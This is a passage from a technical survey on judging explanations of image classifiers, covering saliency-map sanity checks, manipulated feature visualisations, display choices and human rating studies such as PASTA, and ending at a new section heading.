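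Suppose two people look at a heatmap that highlights only a dog's fur. The one who wonders why the model did not answer "Shih-tzu" finds it excellent, while the one who wonders how the model knew it was a dog finds it useless. Both are right about their own question, but neither can tell from the heatmap which question it answers. Removal scores have the same problem, since most of them track the probability of a single class. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* therefore proposes four new scores that cover contrasts and groups. The fix is simpler for human judges, who need to be told the question when they are shown the heatmap.

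## Judging explanations by inspection

The most common way to judge an explanation is to look at it. Researchers with a new heatmap method usually show its heatmaps for a few photographs next to those of older methods, and point out that theirs look sharper or align better with the object. A third of the papers that Nauta and colleagues counted offered no other evidence. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2025 that researchers in many studies still compare heatmaps with objects by eye, though often alongside computed scores.

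Sharpness is a property of the picture, and a heatmap that sits on the object is plausible because it matches what the viewer expected. Neither observation is directly about the model. The match is evidence of faithfulness only if the heatmap would have looked different had the model worked differently, and a viewer cannot tell this from a single heatmap.

### What a look can show

Looking does catch some failures. It was how Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that Guided Backpropagation barely distinguishes a cat from a dog.

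Inspection is also a good source of hypotheses. If the heatmap for "basketball" highlights the players' jerseys, a developer may suspect that the network relies on jerseys, and can then test this with a photograph of a ball on an empty court.

On some images, even an expert cannot say which region the heatmap should highlight. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect damage in photographs of single barley grains. The fungus pink fusarium often tints the whole grain, so there is no smaller region to highlight. For a grain that had lost part of its husk, the researchers were unsure whether the right region was the bare patch or its border.

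### Heatmaps from a network that has learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random numbers in seventeen steps, starting at the output and working back to the first layer. After each step they made new heatmaps of the same photograph. By the end the network retained nothing from its training, so a heatmap that reflected its training should have changed a great deal. They also randomised single layers while keeping the trained weights in the others, and repeated the tests on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

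They measured the change in several ways, including rank correlation, which compares how two heatmaps rank the pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. They computed the rank correlation twice, once with the signs of the scores and once with only their absolute values. On these measures, identical heatmaps score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

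The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed at any step, on any of the networks. For one X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age, the Guided Backpropagation heatmap from a trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the one from a completely random network.

This casts doubt on the early case for Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues favoured because it picked out the tiger cat's stripes. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. The stripes come from Guided Backpropagation, which would probably have shown them with random weights too.

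Integrated Gradients and *gradient × input*, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible through several steps of randomisation, but the positive and negative scores had become scrambled, and the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. Judging these explanations by eye led to the opposite mistake, overlooking a real change.

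Grad-CAM's passing result also depends on the similarity measure. Measured by SSIM, its heatmaps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation, a method that Adebayo and colleagues said had failed.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks to more than 95 per cent accuracy on the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. Its gradient and SmoothGrad heatmaps differed substantially from those of a properly trained network, and its Grad-CAM heatmaps became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation heatmaps also changed, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input kept the digit's shape too, and they thought an analyst who only looked at heatmaps from these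 two methods could conceivably mistake them for legitimate ones.

### Why a heatmap that ignores the model can look right

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, using no classifier and no training. Adebayo and colleagues put its output next to the heatmaps and found it strikingly similar to some of them, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. The edge detector even highlighted features that seemed relevant to the label.

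A bird has more edges than the sky behind it, so any method that finds edges will highlight the bird. A viewer who knows that the label is "junco" then sees a beak and a wing in the heatmap and assumes the network used them to classify the image. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

They also showed mathematically why an untrained convolutional network produces edges. Take a network with one filter, followed by ReLU, whose output is the sum of all the results. In one dimension, the gradient at pixel $j$ is

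$$\frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i a_i\, w_{j-i}$$

where $w$ holds the filter's weights and $a_i$ is 1 if the filter's result at position $i$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In a flat region the $a_i$ are all the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge they differ, and the gradient stands out.

Suppose a row of pixels jumps from brightness 1 to brightness 5, and two networks have the arbitrary filters (0.6, −1, 0.3) and (−0.4, 0.9, −0.3). The table gives the gradients around the jump.

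| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, first filter | 0 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, second filter | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both heatmaps mark the edge, although neither filter has learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues proved this only for a single layer but suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks.

The input can largely determine how a gradient × input explanation looks. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the pixels outside the digit are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the digit's shape still dominated the result.

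### The dispute over the randomisation test

The test became popular. Later researchers accepted that a heatmap should depend on the classifier's weights, but doubted that the test measures this well enough to rank methods.

The first criticisms of randomization-based sanity checks concerned their set-up. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) summarizes them. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out that Integrated Gradients passes if the signs of its attributions are kept. Yona and Greenfeld argued that some methods fail because of the chosen task, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the same method's results can differ greatly across models and tasks.

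Binder and colleagues then found that the randomisation test contradicts another kind of test. They took the thirty patches that each heatmap ranked highest, replaced them one by one with blurred copies, and measured how far the network's output fell. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than all three on the randomisation test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among each neuron's inputs, also clearly beat those three. The blurring test is flawed because it produces pictures unlike any the network was trained on, but the contradiction was large enough to need explaining.

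Part of the explanation is noise. One factor in the SSIM formula is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two heatmaps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both heatmaps are random speckle, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. The test reads a low SSIM as a sign of quality, so a method that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an unearned advantage.

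Randomising a network's upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues saw this effect in VGG16, where LRP heatmaps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish after they had randomised every layer above the twelfth.

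Strong activations also tend to stay important after weights are randomised. One theorem implies that if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one at a neuron with random weights. In ResNets, the shortcuts also carry much of the signal around a randomised layer. Randomising a single layer near the top of a ResNet-34 left the 1,000 class scores correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should not be expected to change much.

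These are good reasons not to expect a complete change halfway through the test, but they do not explain why Guided Backpropagation still gives the same picture at the last step, when no trained layer remains. The edges in the photograph are a better explanation for that.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first version reduces noise by averaging the heatmaps of fifty slightly altered copies of an image before comparing them. It also randomises the network from the bottom up. The second version drops the comparison of pictures. It measures the entropy $\xi$ of a heatmap's scores, which is high when the scores are widely spread, and computes how much it rises after complete randomisation:

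$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network}) - \xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}$$

Averaging made the gradient methods look worse and barely affected Guided Backpropagation, as the criticism predicted. But it reduced the largest gap between methods only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for little of the original result. The entropy version changed the ranking more and put Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, but in some settings it wrongly ranked purely random heatmaps above Grad-CAM.

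The randomisation test remains useful only for detecting failure. Binder and colleagues would use it to check whether randomisation affects the heatmap at all, not to compare methods that pass. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, likewise hold that a method that fails a sanity check has a problem, but that passing is not enough to make it trustworthy.

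Even a yes-or-no test needs someone to decide how much change counts as a pass. Hedström and colleagues found some change for every method they tried and concluded that all of them pass, including Guided Backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had judged to fail. Whatever the threshold, a heatmap from a network that has learned nothing can look as convincing as one from a trained network, and viewers need to see the two side by side to find this out.

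Researchers still read too much into heatmaps passing a weight-randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, an image classifier that produces its own heatmaps. Randomising its weights changed the heatmaps a lot. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but random speckle would have passed the same test.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which studies neurons in models that process text, separates the two uses more carefully. If either of two checks fails, nobody should interpret the neurons. Seven other checks have no pass mark and describe how the results depend on things like the number and length of the prompts.

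### Feature visualisations that show the wrong thing

Feature visualisations are synthetic pictures that maximise the response of one unit of a network, such as a neuron or a feature map. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can make these pictures display almost anything, even though they seem harder to fake because they come from the network itself.

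One demonstration used a unit in Inception-V1 that responds to feathers. An added classifier distinguishes real photographs from synthetic pictures and controls what a new unit does. The new unit copies the feather unit for photographs and a doughnut unit during visualisation, so its visualisation shows a doughnut although it ignores doughnuts in real photographs. A further change made the visualisation show the Mona Lisa. Altering every unit in the last layer in this way reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

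A second technique, which needed no switch, used extra units that are inactive on photographs and respond only to the unusually strong signals that visualisation produces. With this technique, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 gave nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Geirhos and colleagues say that such sabotage, for example by a company that wants to hide something from a regulator, may rarely be plausible, so they also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. If the synthetic picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They set the similarity between two photographs of the same class to 1 and between photographs of different classes to 0. The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, so a "cat" picture was about as similar to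 photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza, and similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers may be harmless, since those respond to simple textures, but the mismatch extended into the layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

They also proved that feature visualisation has a limit that better pictures cannot remove. A visualisation shows where a unit's response is highest, which reveals very little about its response to other images. Suppose one unit responds strongly to all dogs, and another responds strongly to one odd picture of a dog and hardly at all to anything else. If the first unit also responds most strongly to that picture, both units get the same visualisation. The proof shows that, for neural networks in general, visualisations cannot guarantee even that a user can tell whether a unit's response to a new image will be nearer its maximum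 or its minimum. That guarantee is possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but visualisations may still often be informative in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside other evidence, such as real images that activate the unit.

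### Which images, and in which colours

Even when a method depends on the model, the researchers presenting it choose which results to print. If a method gives an attractive heatmap for one photograph in five, researchers who try thirty photographs can expect six attractive heatmaps, enough to fill a figure.

Choosing the photographs at random removes this bias, but a handful is still weak evidence. If a method does well on all of five random photographs, its failure rate across all photographs could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Sixty successes out of sixty would lower that limit to about 5 per cent. Fresz and colleagues point out that a heatmap explains one decision on one image, so it is hard to get beyond anecdotes without evaluating whole datasets.

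Authors can also choose among settings. Tětková and colleagues got different heatmaps when they ran LIME on the same grain and network with two different divisions into superpixels. An author could try several divisions and print only the best-looking heatmap, and readers would have no way of noticing.

Then there is the display. Many methods give each pixel three scores, one each for red, green and blue, and the author has to combine them into one. Suppose a pixel's scores are 0.6, −0.5 and −0.4. Tětková and colleagues compare four ways of combining them:

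| Rule | Result for this pixel | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.1 | Weak evidence against the label |
| Largest score | 0.6 | Strong evidence for the label |
| Largest absolute score | 0.6 | Strong importance, without a sign |
| Root mean square | 0.51 | Fairly strong importance, without a sign |

The colour scale also affects how strong the evidence in a heatmap looks. Most software gives the highest score in each heatmap the darkest shade, so a heatmap that peaks at 0.09 looks as intense as one that peaks at 0.9, although its evidence is much weaker. Tětková and colleagues instead use one scale for a whole set of heatmaps. They set its top at the 99th percentile of the scores because a single extreme pixel would otherwise make everything else look pale. They illustrate these effects with examples but did not test how much the choices influence viewers.

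Thresholds can hide evidence. If the husky's face scores 1 and the snow scores 0.45, a figure that shows only scores above half the maximum leaves out the snow, and the classifier looks sensible. Overlaying the heatmap on the photograph can mislead more subtly. A Grad-CAM heatmap for ResNet50 has only 49 cells, but when stretched over the photograph it can seem to follow the dog's shape, because the photograph supplies the sharp outline. Printing the bare heatmap next to the overlay and stating the scale and any threshold avoids most of these problems.

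### From an impression to a claim that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that such problems share a cause in researchers' reliance on intuitions about individual examples, which in some cases has led to illusory progress. Vivid pictures are persuasive and easy to cherry-pick, and people can read their own expectations into them, as in a Rorschach test. The paper's two case studies are heatmaps and research on single neurons. Meta AI (2020) summarised the proposed remedy as building research around concrete hypotheses that researchers can test directly and prove or disprove.

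"The heatmap sits nicely on the dog's face" is not a testable hypothesis, because no observation of the network would refute it. A testable version might be that covering the face in a hundred new photographs of huskies will at least halve the network's probability for "husky" in eighty of them, while covering an equally large patch elsewhere will rarely do so. This prediction can turn out to be false regardless of how the heatmap looks.

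Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, and add that claims about a model should also be reproducible and predict its behaviour. They see progress in methods that intervene on a network's internal features, because these methods more often yield claims that could be shown to be wrong. Many of these methods still fall short, though the evidence comes mostly from language models. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, or works on one input but not on a similar one. Several different features can also seem to control the same behaviour.

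They also explain why a claim that fits all the available examples can still be wrong. In their example, every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, so a neuron that responds to male doctors may represent either the profession or the gender. Similarly, a unit in the husky classifier that responds to every wolf in the training photographs may detect either wolves or the snow behind them, and looking at more photographs of the same kind will not settle which.

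## Asking people to rate explanations

Researchers who judge heatmaps by eye have often invented the method that produced them, which can bias their judgment. Rating studies reduce this bias by collecting impressions from people with no stake in the result, who answer fixed questions about many explanations. But raters usually see only the image, the label and the explanation, so they know no more than the researchers about how the model reached its decision.

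### Scales, choices and raters

Most studies use an agreement scale, also called a Likert scale. Raters read a statement about an explanation and choose a number, typically from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The statements often come from the satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues.

In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, Mutahar and Miller (2022) compared two explanations of a network that classifies birds. Both used automatically extracted concepts, but one combined them in a weighted sum and the other arranged them in a decision tree, a branching series of tests. Seventy crowdworkers each used one of the explanations to predict the network's labels and then rated it on five items.

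| Statement, shortened | Weighted sum | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how the system classifies inputs | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| I am satisfied with the explanation | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| It is sufficiently detailed | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| It is complete | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| I trust the system because of it | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The tree scored higher on every item, though only the differences in satisfaction and detail were statistically significant. People also predicted the network's label correctly more often with the tree (74.7 per cent of the time) than with the weighted sum (62.8 per cent). But the tree itself gave the same label as the network less often, 78.7 per cent of the time across many settings, against 88.9 per cent for the weighted sum. The participants' ratings did not reflect this gap, though it may have been smaller for the explanations they saw, because they worked with four classes and both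 methods matched the network best with four or fewer.

Rating each quality separately can show where an explanation falls short. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants gave a bounding box with a written report 4.18 out of 5 for understandability and 3.91 for completeness. They gave a heatmap with a chatbot 2.39 for applicability, below the 2.64 they gave to having no explanation. Few rating studies include a no-explanation option, so most can't show whether people rate an explanation worse than none.

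Instead of scoring each explanation on a scale, raters can look at several explanations of the same image side by side and pick the best. This makes small differences easier to detect, because raters do not have to decide for themselves what counts as a 3. However, they will pick a winner even when all the explanations are bad.

Results also depend on what the raters know. Mutahar and Miller chose birds because few people can identify the species, so participants had to rely on the explanation. With photographs of cats and dogs, raters know the right label and already have an idea of what the explanation should show.

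### The PASTA study

The largest rating study of image explanations is PASTA (Perceptual Assessment System for explanaTion of Artificial intelligence), by Kazmierczak and colleagues. They applied 20 explanation methods, 14 producing heatmaps and 6 producing concepts, to seven networks. Many methods work on several networks, so there were 46 combinations of method and network. The 1,000 images came from four datasets of indoor scenes, everyday objects, pets and cars, and monuments. Each image had about 21 explanations, and five people answered six questions about each explanation, which makes about 633,000 ratings. The next largest study that Kazmierczak and colleagues list has 4,050.

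The ratings came from only 24 people, all living in India and aged between 19 and 37. They were trained in deep learning and explanation methods, and met the researchers every week to clear up confusion. With so many ratings from so few people, the results are a precise measure of what these 24 preferred but a much less precise measure of what people in general prefer. The workload is also unclear, because Kazmierczak and colleagues report 147 explanations per annotator, but the total works out to about 4,400 each.

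The last two columns of the table show how well individual annotators and an automatic predictor (described below) agreed with the most common of the five ratings.

| Question, shortened | Quality it was meant to measure | Annotators | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: Does it match how I would explain the label? | Trustworthiness | 0.849 | 0.471 |
| Q2: Can it be trusted? | Trustworthiness | 0.845 | 0.459 |
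| Q3: Is it easy to understand? | Complexity | 0.731 | 0.237 |
| Q4: Would people of any background understand it? | Objectivity | 0.748 | 0.219 |
| Q5: How much did it change after a slight alteration that left the label alone? | Robustness | 0.848 | 0.177 |
| Q6: How much did it change after a strong alteration that changed the label? | Robustness | 0.796 | 0.165 |

Q1 is a direct question about plausibility. Q2 sounds like a question about the model, but its average score is within 0.02 of Q1's for every combination of method and network where both scores are available. The annotators had no way to check whether an explanation deserved trust, so they probably judged whether it matched their own explanation.

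They did distinguish clarity from plausibility. The averages were 3.46 for ease of understanding but only 2.83 for matching their own explanation.

Fifteen of the annotators also wrote down what they would look for in an image. They tended to rate concept explanations slightly higher when the explanations shared more words with what they had written, and Kazmierczak and colleagues list this preference for expected explanations as a possible bias in the data.

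### How much the annotators agreed

The agreement figures use quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the squared differences between two sets of ratings with those expected by chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{observed mean squared difference}}{\text{mean squared difference expected by chance}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 normally means agreement no better than chance. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

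The score of 0.85 looks excellent by this measure, but the method behind it can overstate agreement. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared each annotator's rating with the mode, the most common of the five ratings, and those five included the annotator's own. Suppose five annotators rate a heatmap 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The mode is 4, so two of them match it exactly even though the group is divided.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for an extreme case. If five people ignored the pictures and picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random, the most common number would get 2.29 votes on average. With ties broken at random, the expected kappa between one of these people and the mode is

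$$\frac{2.29 - 1}{4} \approx 0.32$$

The baseline for the annotators' figures is therefore about 0.32 instead of 0. It depends on how evenly people use the scale, so it would be different for Q6, where most ratings were high. A result of 0.85 is still far above this baseline, so the annotators clearly agreed to some extent. Agreement between two annotators, or between one annotator and the mode of the other four, would be a fairer measure and would give a lower figure.

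Raters agreed least on Q3 and Q4, which Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute to those questions being more subjective. This is awkward for rating studies, because raters' opinions should count most on how easy an explanation is to understand. The same explanation may be easy for one person and hard for another, in which case an average rating would hide that difference.

### Heatmaps, concepts and the preference for ResNet50

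Kazmierczak and colleagues report that annotators preferred heatmaps to concept explanations on every question except Q6, where a good explanation should change visibly. They suggest that a picture takes less mental effort to read than a list of concepts, but leave the causes to future work. On Q6, they think the photograph underneath a heatmap makes changes harder to notice.

The preference for heatmaps over concepts is small and depends on how the scores are averaged. If each of the 46 combinations gets equal weight, both formats average 2.82 on Q2, and heatmaps lead by only 3.48 to 3.40 on Q3. Scores differ far more among heatmaps. On Q1, they range from 3.50 for FullGrad (a method that adds up gradients from all the network's layers) on ResNet50 to 2.00 for another gradient-based method on a vision Transformer. The concept explanations also came from different networks than the heatmaps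 did, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from that of the model.

Annotators also gave higher ratings to heatmaps from ResNet50 than to those from ViT-B, a vision Transformer, or from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that researchers developed many explanation methods on ResNet50, so the methods may suit it best. The scores on Q2 support this:

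| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 2.64 | 2.40 |
| EigenCAM | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.28 |
| LIME | 2.49 | 2.98 | 2.74 |
| SHAP | 2.99 | 3.09 | 3.13 |
| Average of all methods applied to all three networks or to the first two | 3.14 | 2.59 | 2.72 |

ResNet50 has no lead with LIME or SHAP, which use only the classifier's output and so work the same way on any architecture. It also has no lead with EigenCAM, which reads the network's internal activations but extracts their main pattern without using gradients. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a convolutional layer, which a Transformer does not have in the same form. The low ratings for ViT-B and CLIP therefore probably depend more on how well the method fits the network than on whether the network uses sensible evidence.

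### Predicting the ratings

Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a program to predict them. A vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, turns the photograph with its heatmap into a list of numbers. For a concept explanation, it does the same with a sentence listing the top concepts. A small network then computes a rating from these numbers and the predicted label. They tested the program on images and methods absent from its training data.

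The best version of the predictor reached a kappa of 0.47 on Q1 and below 0.25 on Q3 to Q6, well below the annotators' scores. Part of the gap is an artefact of the scoring, because each annotator's ratings counted towards the mode and the predictor's did not. Even five people rating at random would beat the predictor on Q3 to Q6 if they were scored this way. The real gap on Q1 is therefore smaller than the difference between the annotators' 0.85 and the predictor's 0.47, but a kappa of 0.47 is still too low for the predictor to replace human raters on individual images.

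To check the predictor, Kazmierczak and colleagues compared its ranking of three methods with that of an earlier benchmark, which measured how closely heatmaps match a model of human attention. They found the rankings consistent. Both put Guided Backpropagation clearly last, but the benchmark put RISE well ahead of Grad-CAM, while the predictor put Grad-CAM slightly ahead.

RISE was also the subject of their most revealing experiment. It hides random parts of an image many times and gives each random mask a weight, which is normally the classifier's score for the label. The weighted masks add up to a heatmap. Kazmierczak and colleagues mixed the predicted rating into the weight:

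$$w = \lambda\, S_{\text{rating}} + (1 - \lambda)\, S_{\text{classifier}}$$

With a moderate $\lambda$, the heatmaps became slightly tidier and covered the object more precisely. With $\lambda = 1$, they began to highlight invented regions and leave out real ones. This is expected because at $\lambda = 1$ the formula no longer includes the classifier's score, so the classifier affects the heatmap only through its label. A heatmap made this way shows what people would like, according to the predictor. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that it neglects the model's true behaviour.

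Other researchers now use general-purpose language models as judges, though mostly for written explanations. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) compares such a judge with people on 192 concept explanations of image labels. Agreement was 0.92 for conciseness but 0.64 for whether the explanation separated the label from its alternatives, which requires thinking about other classes as well as reading the text. *OpenVAM* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to score written accounts of what draws the eye in a picture by comparing them with reference answers. An ordinary classifier's heatmap has no reference answer, so a judge of this kind could only imitate the impressions of human raters.

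### Ratings and faithfulness

Kazmierczak and colleagues also checked whether people gave higher ratings to more faithful heatmaps. They measured faithfulness by altering the highlighted pixels, then the other pixels, in four different ways and recording how the classifier's confidence changed. The strongest correlation with any question was 0.11, for Q1 with black patches, so faithfulness accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in those ratings. With ROAD, which removes pixels more carefully by filling them in from their surroundings, the correlation was 0.03.

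This is some of the best evidence that ratings and faithfulness are different things, but the low correlations could have other causes. Under ROAD, nearly every method scored about 0.02 on ViT-B and CLIP, so there was hardly any variation to correlate with the ratings. Noise in either measure can also lower correlations. Ratings were more closely related to how much a heatmap changed when the researchers added noise to the image. Heatmaps that changed a lot tended to get lower scores on Q1, with a correlation of about −0.3.

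Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, kept the explanation method fixed and compared three ways of training the network. The first was ordinary training. The second was adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with tiny changes chosen to fool it. The third combined adversarial training with a filter that blurs the feature maps early in the network.

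They showed plain gradient heatmaps from all three networks to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The heatmaps were for small images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Each student rated 60 heatmaps in random order, without knowing which network each one came from. The ratings used two statements adapted from the satisfaction scale. One was that the explanation gave sufficient information to understand the decision, and the other was "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." At the end, the students saw the three heatmaps for the same image together and chose the most comprehensible.

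| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, out of 5 | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust, out of 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy on clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness on clothing (ROAD) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness on photographs (ROAD) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

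Bhusal and colleagues present the ratings as confirmation that their training method improves explanations, but they do not compare the ratings with the accuracy figures. Trust rose by a full point for networks that make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images, while the faithfulness of the heatmaps barely changed. This suggests that a better-looking heatmap can increase people's trust in a classifier even when the classifier is less accurate.

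Adversarial training made the networks much harder to fool. When an attacker altered the clothing images, accuracy was 67.7 per cent with adversarial training and 9.5 per cent without, so someone who expects attacks should prefer the adversarially trained network. But the students were judging classifications of unaltered images, and could learn nothing about attacks from the heatmaps. The faithfulness scores are also only a rough guide here, because removing the same pixels can affect different networks differently.

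The students' comments help show what they were rating. They called the heatmaps from ordinary training "too noisy", complained of "highlighting irrelevant pixels", and said that one of the blurred network's heatmaps "better matches the object". A student can see that a pixel is irrelevant to recognising a shoe, but not whether it affected the network's output. Each of the three sets of heatmaps shows the exact gradient of its network's class score, so the noise after ordinary training is a property of that network, and a tidier heatmap of it would have been less accurate.

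In the side-by-side comparison, a clear majority chose the blurred network's heatmap, but its average rating for sufficiency was 3.33, only just above "neither agree nor disagree".

### What a rating mixes together

A single rating can reflect how clear an explanation is, how familiar it looks and whether the rater agrees with the label. For Q1 in PASTA, raters judge whether the explanation matches how they would explain the predicted class. If a network labels a Gothic church "Baroque", a rater who knows the difference would have no explanation of that label to compare with the network's. CLIP classified the monuments poorly, so some of the low ratings for its explanations may reflect disagreement with its labels.

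Even a visual quality such as simplicity has no consistent effect on ratings. In PASTA, sparser heatmaps got slightly lower ratings, and the predictor favoured large ones. Bhusal and colleagues found higher ratings for networks with sparser heatmaps. These results are compatible if people mainly like solid shapes that lie on the object. Making a speckled heatmap sparser brings it closer to such a shape, but shrinking one that is already solid does the opposite.

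A plausible but wrong explanation can be harder to spot in words than in pictures. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to name the concepts that VGG16 used for an image and explain their role. For a picture labelled "cheeseburger", one concept was wooden sticks in parallel. GPT-4o explained that the concept had picked out the French fries, which people often serve with cheeseburgers. This may be true, but a fluent writer could produce a similar story for almost any concept and label.

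Twenty-one volunteers rated such texts for eight images, choosing "agree", "not sure" or "disagree". They agreed 78 per cent of the time that a concept's name fitted its example pictures, which they could check by looking. They agreed 65 per cent of the time that the explanation was useful for understanding the prediction, which they could not check. When they accepted the name, the highlighted area and the reasoning, they called the explanation useful 92 per cent of the time. Kůr and colleagues see this as a sign of high perceived value, but a coherent but false explanation could get the same result. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) cites several studies in which plausible written explanations led people to rely on wrong predictions.

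People can give high ratings to explanations that don't help them tell which label is being explained. Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, showed people heatmaps from VGG16 for five photographs of the same kind of bird and asked whether the heatmaps focused on the same parts. FullGrad got the highest rating of nine methods, 4.51 out of 5, and Grad-CAM the lowest, 3.22. In a separate test with other animals, people saw heatmaps for the network's four most likely labels and had to find the one for the correct label. They succeeded 43.9 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM but only 23.7 per cent with FullGrad, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

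FullGrad probably highlights the whole animal whatever the label is, which would explain both of its results, but this isn't certain because the two tests used different photographs. FullGrad on ResNet50 was also the combination that PASTA's annotators rated highest on Q1, which suggests that people can rate a heatmap very highly even if it doesn't show why the network chose one label over another.

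### The case for asking anyway

Ratings are still useful because explanations are for people, and one that nobody can follow has failed even if it is perfectly faithful. Kazmierczak and colleagues make this argument for PASTA, and add that computed scores leave out the person who has to use the explanation. Asking readers is the obvious way to find out whether a colour scale is confusing or a list of concepts is too long. Their answers can be wrong, since people may feel that they understand something when they do not, but researchers can test their understanding separately.

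When intelligibility conflicts with faithfulness, it is hard to decide how much weight to give it. Mutahar and Miller accept a loss of about ten percentage points in fidelity for a tree that people can follow, arguing that understanding sometimes matters more than accuracy. That loss is defensible for teaching someone roughly how a bird classifier works, but much harder to defend for an audit, where the cases the tree gets wrong may be the ones the auditor is looking for.

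Kazmierczak and colleagues propose keeping ratings and faithfulness on separate axes, so that a high rating cannot make up for low faithfulness. They also ran several methods on ResNet50 for each image and kept the finished heatmap with the highest predicted rating, which was FullGrad's nearly half the time. Average faithfulness was 0.063 for the chosen heatmaps and 0.058 for all of them, so choosing by predicted rating did not measurably reduce faithfulness. This is only limited reassurance, because both figures are low. But every candidate came from a method that used the network, unlike the heatmaps that RISE produced when guided only by the predicted rating.

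## Testing what people can do with an explanation

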